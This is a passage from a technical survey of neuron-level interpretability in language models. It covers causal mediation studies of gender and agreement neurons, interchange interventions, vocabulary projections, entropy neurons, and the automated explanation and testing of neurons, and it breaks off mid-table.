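This result partly follows from the method. Swapping all 768 embedding dimensions at the profession word turns "nurse" into "man" before the first layer, so it must produce the total effect. The embedding is one of 13 equally sized layers, so it contains 7.7% of the neurons. That share would be enough even in a model where the effect was not concentrated in a few neurons, so the 4% should be compared with 7.7% instead of 100%.

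The early peak was also specific to GPT-2. In BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, the effects declined more gradually over the layers, and in Transformer-XL they rose over the first third. Vig and colleagues had no convincing explanation for these differences.

### Verb agreement in English

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the same analysis to subject-verb agreement. They studied five sizes of GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. The neurons are again dimensions of the layers' outputs. They expanded the templates from the study of LSTM number units and drew 300 prompts for each of six structures:

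| Structure | Example | Subject next to verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete confuses | yes |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | yes |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | no |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | no |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | no |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | no |

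The changed prompt switches the subject between singular and plural, for example from "athlete" to "athletes". The ratio is the probability of the verb form that is wrong for the original prompt divided by the probability of the form that is right for it. If a model makes the right form for each prompt 50 times as likely as the wrong one, the ratio rises from 0.02 to 50, a total effect of 2,499. When the subject was next to the verb, the total effects in GPT-2 were between 1,000 and 5,000. Adverbs increased them, and phrases with another noun reduced them. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects.

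Finlayson and colleagues then examined the 5% of neurons with the largest indirect effects in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects grew towards the last layer when the subject and verb were adjacent. When even one adverb separated them, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the end. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as two mechanisms, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. XLNet's pattern was similar for every sentence structure, which they tentatively attribute to its training on many different word orders.

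The difference at the end of the network may have a simpler cause. If the researchers swapped values only at the changed word, as Vig and colleagues did, the last layer's value at the subject can affect the next word only when the subject is the last word of the prompt. When an adverb follows the subject, no later attention layer can carry the value to the position where the model predicts the verb, so the effect must be zero. This would not explain the peak in the upper-middle layers, but it would weaken the contrast as evidence for two mechanisms.

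In larger versions of GPT-2, the peak effects were lower and more spread out over the layers, while the overall pattern stayed similar.

To find out whether the same neurons matter for different structures, Finlayson and colleagues measured the overlap between the top 5% of neurons for each pair of structures. They compared this overlap with a similarity score based on features such as the number of words between subject and verb. More similar structures tended to share more of these neurons. The match was closest in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers. However, they selected the layer with the best match for each model, so these results show the relationship at its strongest. In DistilGPT-2, the overlap increased up to the upper-middle layers and was almost zero in the last layer.

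Later work addresses the same question. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports shared units for different types of agreement in large language models. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) notes that causal studies have hardly examined how far syntactic structures share finer components such as attention heads.

### Verb agreement in several languages

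In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) translated some of these sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They studied XGLM (which generates text from left to right), multilingual BERT (which fills in blanks) and a separate BERT-like model for each language. In every language, the layer pattern again depended on whether the subject and verb were adjacent.

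They compared the 30 neurons with the largest indirect effects for each structure and language. Two random sets of 30 from multilingual BERT's 9,984 neurons would have about an 8.6% chance of sharing at least one neuron. Within English, different structures shared significantly more neurons than expected by chance in both multilingual models. Between languages, the overlap was significant for all structures in XGLM but for few in multilingual BERT. The overlap between languages was much lower than the overlap between structures within one language, so most agreement neurons were specific to a language even in XGLM.

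As a control, Mueller and colleagues repeated the search with changes unrelated to agreement. They swapped words between common pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", or between typical descriptions such as "red apple" and "square T.V." The neurons found for these changes had almost no overlap with the agreement neurons, so the agreement neurons probably do not just track which words often occur together.

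They also swapped growing groups of neurons. For simple agreement in English, they recorded how many neurons it took to match the total effect and how many gave the largest effect:

| Model | Neurons to match the total effect | Neurons at the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| XGLM | 4.5% | 16.5% |

The first column is misleading for multilingual BERT. Its total effect was close to 0, so almost any group of helpful neurons would match it. The largest effect was about 340, so many other neurons must work against agreement when all of them are swapped together. Mueller and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's answers can underestimate how sensitive its neurons are to grammar. But swapping only some neurons also mixes activations from a singular and a plural prompt, a combination that no real prompt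 would produce. Part of the large effect may be the model's response to this mixture.

### From single pairs to averages

Researchers average the effects across pairs of prompts to obtain a global finding, but a few large increases can dominate the mean of relative changes, because a relative change can never fall below −1 but has no upper limit. Suppose a swap raises the ratio from 0.2 to 2.0 on one prompt and lowers it from 2.0 to 0.2 on another. The effects are 9 and −0.9, with a mean of 4.05, even though the second change is the reverse of the first. The logarithm of the ratio, which equals the logit difference, changes by 2.3 and −2.3, with a mean of 0.

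Averages can also hide differences between groups of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the mean total effect was 112.3 overall, but 129.4 for professions stereotyped as female and 15.2 for those stereotyped as male.

The averages cover only sentences that the templates can produce. Templates make it easy to change one word and keep the rest of the sentence fixed, and the model is less likely to have memorized artificial sentences. But the changed words usually have to be single tokens, which favours common words and widely used languages. Mueller and colleagues had to leave out XLM-R, another multilingual model, because it split too many of their nouns and verbs. Each test is also a choice between two fixed answers, so the results don't show what else a neuron does in ordinary text.

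### How a swap differs from ablation

A swap measures only the part of a neuron's contribution that differs between the two prompts, as does an attribution score with a matching sentence as its baseline. Zero ablation measures the whole contribution. Resampling also takes the replacement value from another prompt, but that prompt is chosen at random and can differ from the original in many ways, whereas the prompts in a pair ideally differ in only one.

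Finlayson and colleagues compared swapping activations with setting them to zero in the attention heads of GPT-2 small. When they swapped values between singular and plural prompts, the effects were both positive and negative and mostly added up to about 0. When they set the heads to zero, one head in the first layer mattered for every structure. The model therefore relies on this head, although the head always focuses on the second word of the prompt, whether the subject is singular or plural.

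### Testing what a value represents

An indirect effect measures how much a swap changes the output, but not whether the new output is the expected one. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use swaps to test whether a simple algorithm explains a network's behaviour. The researcher matches each of the algorithm's intermediate values to a location in the network. An interchange intervention then replaces the activations at a location with those from another input, and the algorithm predicts what the output should be.

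Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one location stores the sum of the first two. The network reads (1, 2, 3), but the activations at this location come from a run on (4, 5, 6). Different hypotheses predict different outputs:

| What the location stores | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| The first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
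| The final sum | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

Only an output of 12 supports the hypothesis. An output of 15 would be a larger effect, but it would count as a failure. To pass completely, the network has to match the algorithm for every pair of inputs:

$$N^{L\leftarrow b}(a)=C^{S\leftarrow b}(a)\quad\text{for all }a,b$$

The left side is the network's output on input $a$ when the activation at location $L$ is replaced with its value on input $b$. The right side is the algorithm's output on $a$ when its intermediate value $S$ is replaced in the same way. If every intermediate value passes this test, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it correctly describes the effects of these interventions while leaving out the network's details.

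Geiger and colleagues tested this on a difficult set of logical inference problems, where a fine-tuned BERT was 88.5% accurate and a bidirectional LSTM 46.3%. One of the algorithm's intermediate values was the logical relation between the object phrases of the two sentences. The locations tested were whole vectors at a given layer and token, so the results are not about single neurons. A single neuron would pass the same test only if it carried the whole intermediate value.

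No location passed on every pair, so they measured partial success. They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, tested all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest subset of examples in which every pair passed in both directions. The subset also had to contain at least one pair for which the algorithm predicted a changed answer, because a location with no effect on the answer passes whenever the answer should stay the same. For nearly all the intermediate values, the subsets were sizeable in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM. The best location for the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

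Within such a subset, the algorithm explains the effects of the swaps. But the researchers identified the subset only after testing its members, and they took the best result from many locations, so the subset's size doesn't show how well the explanation would predict swaps with new examples. Even so, the test was much more selective than probing, which detected information about the object phrases at almost every location examined.

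*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns the test into a training method, in which a network learns to produce the outputs the algorithm predicts after a swap.

### Does the result depend on the chosen counterfactual?

Changing "nurse" to "man" also removes the profession. A neuron that responds to medical jobs could therefore have an indirect effect even if it carries no information about gender. Changing "nurse" to another word might select different neurons.

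Vig and colleagues have some evidence that the results depend on the replacement word. When they changed the profession to "person" and measured the probability of "they", the total effects for the four smaller versions of GPT-2 fell to between 7.5 and 12.5. In GPT-2 medium, the neuron effects were also spread much more evenly over the layers. They take this as a sign that the model has no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. But this comparison changes both the replacement word and the measured pronoun, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement word.

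The objection rules out claims about a neuron's importance in general, but not claims about a stated contrast. A causal effect always compares one condition with another. A drug, for example, can work better than a placebo but worse than another drug. To make a broader claim, a researcher can repeat the test with other replacements and keep the neurons that matter each time. Unrelated changes, like the word pairs that Mueller and colleagues used, can help rule out other explanations, but neither step covers contrasts that nobody has thought to test.

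### Benchmarks that score neurons

Studies that use different sentences and measures are hard to compare, so researchers have begun to use shared benchmarks. Arora and colleagues took their agreement test for Llama 3.1 8B from one that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. For each of its four sentence types, they selected neurons with 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts and tested them on 40 new pairs. The benchmark scores a whole circuit by the logit difference $m$ between the right and wrong verb forms:

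$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{Completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average result for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every unit ablated, $m(C)$ the result with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\bar C)$ the result with only the circuit ablated. If the intact model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1, the circuit alone 4.6 and the model without the circuit 1.4, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.1. Despite its name, completeness is best when it is 0, because then nothing outside the circuit can do the task.

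Together, the two scores can reveal redundancy. If two neurons carry the same information and either is enough on its own, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, the best score. But removing that circuit leaves the other neuron in place, so completeness is also 1, which is the worst score for that measure.

This benchmark uses the pairs to select neurons, but its test replaces activations with their averages. A high score therefore shows that a group of neurons is sufficient for agreement in these sentence types, but not what each neuron represents. The benchmark also counts the same neuron at two word positions as two units.

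The main findings of Arora and colleagues also held when they selected neurons without pairing singular sentences with plural counterparts. The advantage of MLP neurons over the MLP's output dimensions therefore does not depend on using such pairs for selection. Their selection method, RelP, also outperformed the other attribution methods they compared on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a second test of circuit finding.

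## Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

Researchers can use a neuron's output weights to work out which words it makes more or less likely. These weights are the same for every text, so this doesn't require running the model, unlike ablation, attribution and activation swaps.

Leaving out biases, the output of an MLP block is a sum with one term for each neuron:

$$m=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

Neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output vector $v_i$, which is column $i$ of the down-projection. To predict the next word, the model multiplies the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which has a vector $e_w$ for every word $w$. The neuron therefore adds $a_i\,(e_w\cdot v_i)$ to the score of $w$. The product $e_w\cdot v_i$, called the vocabulary projection, depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it for every word and sort the vocabulary by it. A positive activation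 promotes the words at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 and its projections are 0.4 on "tea" and 0 on "table". The neuron adds 1.2 to the score of "tea" and nothing to the score of "table", so the odds of "tea" against "table" rise by a factor of 3.3. If the projection were 0.4 on every word, the probabilities wouldn't change.

This calculation leaves out any later layers that use the neuron's output. It also leaves out the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model calculates the scores. A neuron with a projection of 0 on two words can therefore still change their scores. Suppose the scores are 6 and 2, and the neuron's output vector is large enough to double the divisor. The scores fall to 3 and 1, which reduces the odds of the first word over the second from about 55 to 1 to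 about 7 to 1.

Unlike a label based on top examples, a projection doesn't depend on the choice of corpus. But it doesn't show when the neuron is active, or how strongly. Voita and colleagues found dead neurons in OPT, which never activated in 20 million tokens. A projection would still list promoted words for these neurons, because they have output vectors too.

### Keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) describe each MLP neuron as a small memory. The neuron's input weights are a key that matches patterns in the text, and its output vector is a value that holds information about the words likely to follow. They studied a 16-layer transformer with 65,536 MLP neurons, trained on Wikipedia.

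They still needed a corpus to interpret the keys. For ten neurons in each layer, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings with the highest activations and asked graduate students to find patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for all 160 neurons. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as texts ending in "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, more were semantic, such as texts about television programmes. Three matching texts would be unlikely in a random sample of sentences, but comparing the neurons with random directions would be a stricter test. In BERT's output, Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions as often as for single dimensions.

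Geva and colleagues then projected the output vectors and checked whether each neuron's top word was the word that actually followed its top example. The words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose quickly to 3.5%. That is still low, but far above the 0.0004% expected for a random word. The test is strict because it compares one word with one example. For one neuron that promotes "part", 92% of its top 50 examples continued with that word, as in "owing in large part", but for a neuron that promotes "jail" the figure was only 4%.

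One possible reason for the poor match in lower layers is that they represent words differently from the final layer. Projecting their output vectors would then produce the wrong words.

A second study, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a neuron's top words have something in common. Annotators read the 30 highest-scoring words for ten neurons per layer in the same Wikipedia model and in a 12-layer GPT-2, looking for patterns shared by at least four words. The table gives the share of top words that belonged to a pattern. For neurons and whole blocks, it leaves out patterns of common function words and punctuation.

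| Projected vector | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector of one neuron | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole MLP block | 19.7% | 11.8% |

One GPT-2 neuron, for example, promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". The annotators found such patterns in every layer, so projections from lower layers can be meaningful even when the top word rarely matches the next word in the text.

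### How the contributions add up

The low figures for whole blocks make sense because a block's output combines many neurons. In the 2020 study, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical text. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to "cat" and 2 to "dog", while another adds 3 to "bird" and 2 to "dog". "Dog" then has the highest total, 4, although it is neither neuron's top word.

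Predictions also develop from layer to layer. For about a third of the texts, the model's final prediction was already the top word in the first few layers, and this share rose quickly from layer 10. When an MLP block changed the top word, the new top word usually differed from the block's own. Geva and colleagues suggested that a block might work by lowering the probability of the leading candidate.

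Their 2022 results suggest the opposite. They examined the ten neurons that contributed most in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. For words that moved into first place and stayed there, the largest contribution to the score averaged 8.5 and the smallest −4.9. For words that lost first place, the averages were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean contribution was close to zero. Words therefore lost first place mostly because others gained more. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading word's score.

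Geva and colleagues also used projections to pick ten GPT-2 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". They clamped these neurons to an activation of 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment confirms that projections can help predict how neurons affect the output, at least when researchers activate them strongly.

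### Neurons that act through normalization

Projections are least informative for the "entropy neurons" that Gurnee and colleagues described among GPT-2's universal neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how these neurons work. They searched the last layer for neurons with large output vectors whose projections hardly differ from word to word. Training penalizes large weights, so these vectors would be unlikely to stay large if the neurons did nothing useful.

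GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix converts 768 dimensions into scores for 50,257 tokens. About a dozen directions in this space have almost no effect on any score, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. The neurons therefore make the residual stream larger with almost no direct effect on the scores. The final normalization then divides by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between the tokens' scores. The model becomes less confident but usually still prefers the same token.

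To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its mean and measured the average absolute change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. This is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated the ablation while keeping the normalization's divisor at its original value, which gives the direct effect. The share of the effect that depends on the divisor is:

$$1-\frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

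If the total effect is 0.05 and the direct effect is 0.01, normalization explains 80% of the total. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for 100 randomly selected neurons, but the direct effect was much smaller than the total for six entropy neurons. Normalization explained about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where these neurons must also work in some other way. The attribution method RelP holds normalization's divisor constant, so it would underestimate the effect of entropy neurons.

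One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small seems to act as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right but preventing very large losses when it is confidently wrong. The researchers also gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repetition, which makes the next token easy to predict. When they stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average over the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became far more confident.

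Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They studied these mainly in Pythia-410M because its training text is public. They ablated each neuron, restored the part of the scores that follows word frequency, and measured the loss again. For five selected neurons, the restoration removed a substantial share of the ablation's effect on the loss, which shows that these neurons act partly through word frequency.

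The ablation showed that one of these neurons moves the model's predictions closer to the overall word frequencies. Its weights suggest the opposite, because its output vector lowers the scores of common words. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common words more often than their frequency justifies, and that the neuron corrects for this. A researcher can discover this only by comparing the neuron's contribution with the rest of the model's output.

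### When one neuron needs two descriptions

In a model with ReLU, activations are never negative, so a neuron that promotes "tea" can never suppress it directly. Gated blocks work differently. They are standard in many recent open models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) notes. With input $x$, a gated neuron's activation in these models is:

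$$a=\text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)$$

If the gate's product is 3, SiLU gives 2.86. The activation is then 2.86 when $w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$ is 1 and −2.86 when it is −1. If the neuron's projection on "tea" is 0.4, it adds 1.14 to the word's score in the first case and subtracts 1.14 in the second.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) reports a neuron in OLMo 7B whose activation can be positive or negative. When the model is not already predicting "when", the activation is negative and promotes "when" if the context suggests words related to time. If the context does not suggest such words, the activation is positive and suppresses "when". A single description would cover only half of this behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that both signs can be common.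 In one Gemma 3 4B neuron, positive and negative values of $w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$ were equally frequent when the gate was open.

Gerstner and Schütze also compared what neurons read with what they write, using only the weights of 12 models. A neuron tends to strengthen what it detects if $w_{\text{up}}$ and the output vector point in similar directions, and to weaken what it detects if they point in opposite directions. In all 12 models, the typical neuron leaned towards strengthening in the early and middle layers and towards weakening in the last ones. However, Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT's early layers that suppress the token they detect. Results from older models without gates may therefore not hold for current ones.

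Even the input and output weights together can be misleading. The weights of one OLMo neuron suggest that it suppresses "again" whenever the model starts to predict it. On real text, however, it sometimes promoted "again" when the word was already a plausible continuation. In these cases the gate's product was slightly negative, so SiLU's output was too, which reversed the sign of the activation. Gerstner and Schütze noticed this only because they also examined the neuron's activations on 20 million tokens.

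### Splitting a neuron's weights into concepts

A polysemantic neuron's projection can mix words from several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that tries to separate these concepts without running the model. It relies on kurtosis, which is high when a few words have extreme projections and the rest are close together. For example, the kurtosis is about 98 if one word in 100 has a projection of 10 and the others have 0, but only 1 if half the words have a projection of 1 and the other half have −1.

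Starting from one of a neuron's weight vectors $w$, the method looks for a nearby vector $v$ with high kurtosis by minimizing:

$$\mathcal L=-\lambda\log\big(1+\text{Kurt}(z)\big)+1-\cos(w,v)$$

The vector $z$ contains the projections of $v$ onto all words, and $\lambda$ sets how much kurtosis matters relative to staying close to $w$. After finding one such vector, called a vocabulary channel, the method masks the words with the most extreme projections and searches again. It does this 50 times per weight vector.

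Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel in words. In the first test, a language model was given another prompt to write 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. In the second, a language model was given a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options. The comparison method represented each neuron by the sparse autoencoder features closest to its weights.

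| Test | Llama, layer 18 | Llama, layer 22 | Gemma, layer 4 | Gemma, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description activates neuron: ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Description activates neuron: best autoencoder result | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Correct description picked: ROTATE | 55% | 49% | 55% | 60% |
| Correct description picked: best autoencoder result | 44% | 41% | 42% | 49% |

Guessing would score 20% on the second test. ROTATE did better throughout, but in Gemma more than half of its channels failed the first test. The autoencoders were also at a disadvantage, because their developers trained them to represent the residual stream, not to decompose single neurons.

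In an ablation, the researchers removed one channel from a neuron's gate weights. The gate's activation fell close to zero on texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed on others. Some of this drop is expected, because they assigned each text to the channel that best matched its vector. Removing a channel from the output vector had a similar effect. When they prompted the model to describe the vector's content, the channel's own words appeared 87% to 90% less often, while removing a different channel made them slightly more frequent.

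Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channels into two descriptions per neuron, one for positive and one for negative activations. On 150 Llama neurons, they compared these with descriptions that an earlier automated method had based on top examples. For texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, a language model chose the new descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the 100 texts with the strongest activations, the new descriptions nearly tied with those from a simpler method that combined top examples with projections. The channels can be found without any text, but a language model described them using each channel's top words and its top examples from a corpus of two million tokens, so the descriptions can still reflect the choice of corpus.

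## Explaining neurons in written sentences and testing the explanations

A language model can describe a neuron's top examples in a sentence. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to do this for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. The descriptions are short phrases such as "days of the week". Each is based on a few dozen texts at most, but sounds like a global finding because it doesn't mention any particular text.

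### From top examples to a score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and find the 20 with the neuron's highest activations.
2. Show GPT-4 examples from these texts, with the neuron's activation at each token, and ask for a short explanation of what activates it.
3. Give GPT-4 only the explanation and a text, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. In this role, GPT-4 is the "simulator".
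4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The prediction in the third step is a weighted average. If the simulator gives 8 a probability of 70% and 6 a probability of 30%, the predicted activation is 7.4. The researchers scored each explanation on ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small sample of random texts alone might not activate them at all.

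Most scores were low, with an average of 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. In a summary with the same title, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, scored at least 0.8, but that most of these well-explained neurons are not very interesting. A later analysis of the same data found about 1,700 neurons with scores that high, or just under 0.6%.

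An explanation may score low because it is wrong, because the simulator misapplies it, or because the neuron is polysemantic and responds to too many things for one sentence to cover. Explanations written by people scored higher than GPT-4's, so GPT-4's explanations were part of the problem. Polysemantic neurons were probably another part. When the researchers searched layer 10 for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, the combinations scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. The search optimized this score, however, so the comparison favours the combinations.

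Bills and colleagues also ran an ablation check. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. They compared this change with the effect of setting the neuron to its mean:

$$\text{Ablation score}=1-\frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

Each $D$ is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the normal probabilities. If $D$ is 0.004 for the simulated activations and 0.010 for the mean, the score is 0.6. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the mean scores 0. The check took a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred explanations with higher scores.

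The ablation score measures whether the simulated activations can replace the real ones, not whether the explanation describes the neuron's effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could signal to later layers that the next word should start with a capital letter, or could help count sentences. "Full stops" would be an equally good explanation in both cases.

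### What one sentence claims

Read literally, "days of the week" makes two claims about a neuron's activation, and readers often infer a third about its effect. Each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would match it |
|---|---|
| The neuron is active on days of the week | Its activation on all seven days, in many kinds of sentence |
| It is inactive on everything else | A sample of all the text that activates it, weakly or strongly, from several corpora |
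| The model uses it to process days of the week | Changing the neuron alters answers that depend on the day |

The second claim is the hardest to support because a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. The description "days of the week" leaves out the dataset.

A high correlation doesn't establish either of the first two claims. Suppose the scored texts contain 100 tokens:

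| Tokens | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days of the week | 10 | 10 |
| 10 unrelated words | 1 | 0 |
| 85 other words | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.99 because the strong activations dominate it. If we count every activation above 0, the explanation's precision is 5/5 = 100%, but its recall is only 5/15 = 33%, because it misses 10 of the 15 tokens that activate the neuron.

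The correlation can also be high when an explanation's precision is poor. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation predicts is wrong. But if one text in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts contains it, so the explanation would almost always get a perfect score.

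EleutherAI, a research organization, describes a similar problem with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers all the feature's activations but is too broad. Simulation scoring tends to give high scores to such explanations, because the scored texts may contain few other uses of "stop".

### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. In their observational test, they checked whether a neuron is active on exactly the strings its explanation describes.

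To measure precision, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each one. They then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the faulty ones.

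Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, which gave an F1 score of 0.56. So 36% of the strings that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the strings that activated it did not fit the explanation. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real ones contain information. Precision was higher, at 0.78, for explanations about the form of words, such as spelling.

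Among these 300 neurons, the simulation score did not predict which explanations were accurate, and its correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, the scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. The test also counts any activation above zero, so a very weak activation can count as a miss. This makes the standard stricter than Bills and colleagues intended when they described top-activating behaviour.

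Some of the errors had a pattern. The neuron explained as "days of the week" was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it often missed days that did not follow "on", so a more accurate explanation would have mentioned the preposition. A neuron explained as "small or minor changes" was about as active on words for large changes. In at least 6 of 100 explanations that Huang and colleagues read closely, the neuron also responded to the opposite of the stated concept. In most cases, the extra strings that activated the neuron were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of their own.

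The second test checks whether the model uses the neuron as the explanation says. For explanations about years, the researchers can prompt the model with "The year after 2023 is" and set the neuron to the value it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. This is the interchange intervention that Geiger and colleagues used on whole vectors.

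Huang and colleagues chose six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept they designed two tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve, such as naming a country's capital, and tested 256 pairs of prompts per task. They ranked the neurons by how confidently the explanations linked them to the concept and swapped a growing share of them, from 1% to 100%.

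On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, though explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose activations closely followed the concept in the test prompts had far larger effects. In the first layer, swapping the top 20% of neurons ranked by this measure produced 80% of the effect of swapping them all. This ranking had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, but it shows that some neurons did have a causal role.

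Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected. Their tests don't rule out neurons with this effect in other models, such as the one for state capitals that Arora and colleagues rescaled in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The tests also don't show what the explained neurons do, since a neuron that detects numbers may not help the model compare them.

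### A graph of tokens instead of a sentence

Part of the difficulty is that the explanations are vaguely worded. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to". Wording such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta or flour counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, had already built explanations that a computer can apply without interpreting any wording. They studied a small generative transformer with six layers and 3,072 MLP neurons in each. Its activation function, SoLU, discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once, which makes single neurons easier to interpret. The method starts with a neuron's top examples:

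1. Find the token with the highest activation in each example. Starting from that token alone, add earlier tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half its original value, and discard the rest of the text.
2. Replace each remaining earlier token with a blank. The tokens whose removal lowers the activation most are the important context.
3. Have DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, suggest substitutes for the important tokens. Keep those that leave at least half of the activation.
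4. Combine the resulting sequences into a graph, with the activating tokens at one end and the necessary context leading up to them.

If a neuron's activation on "except" is 8 in the full text and 5 when only "everyone except" remains, the rest of the text can be removed. Substitution might then add other words that keep the neuron active when they replace "everyone". One published graph describes such a neuron, which is active on "except" after any of several words. Given a new text, the graph predicts an activation wherever one of its sequences occurs and 0 everywhere else.

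To test the graphs, Foote and colleagues split each neuron's 20 top examples in half, building the graph from ten and testing it on the other ten. A neuron counted as firing on a token if its activation there was more than half of its maximum. An earlier paper on the method, *N2G* (2023), describes the results for 50 random neurons per layer:

| Layer | Precision on firing tokens | Recall on firing tokens |
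|---|---|---|
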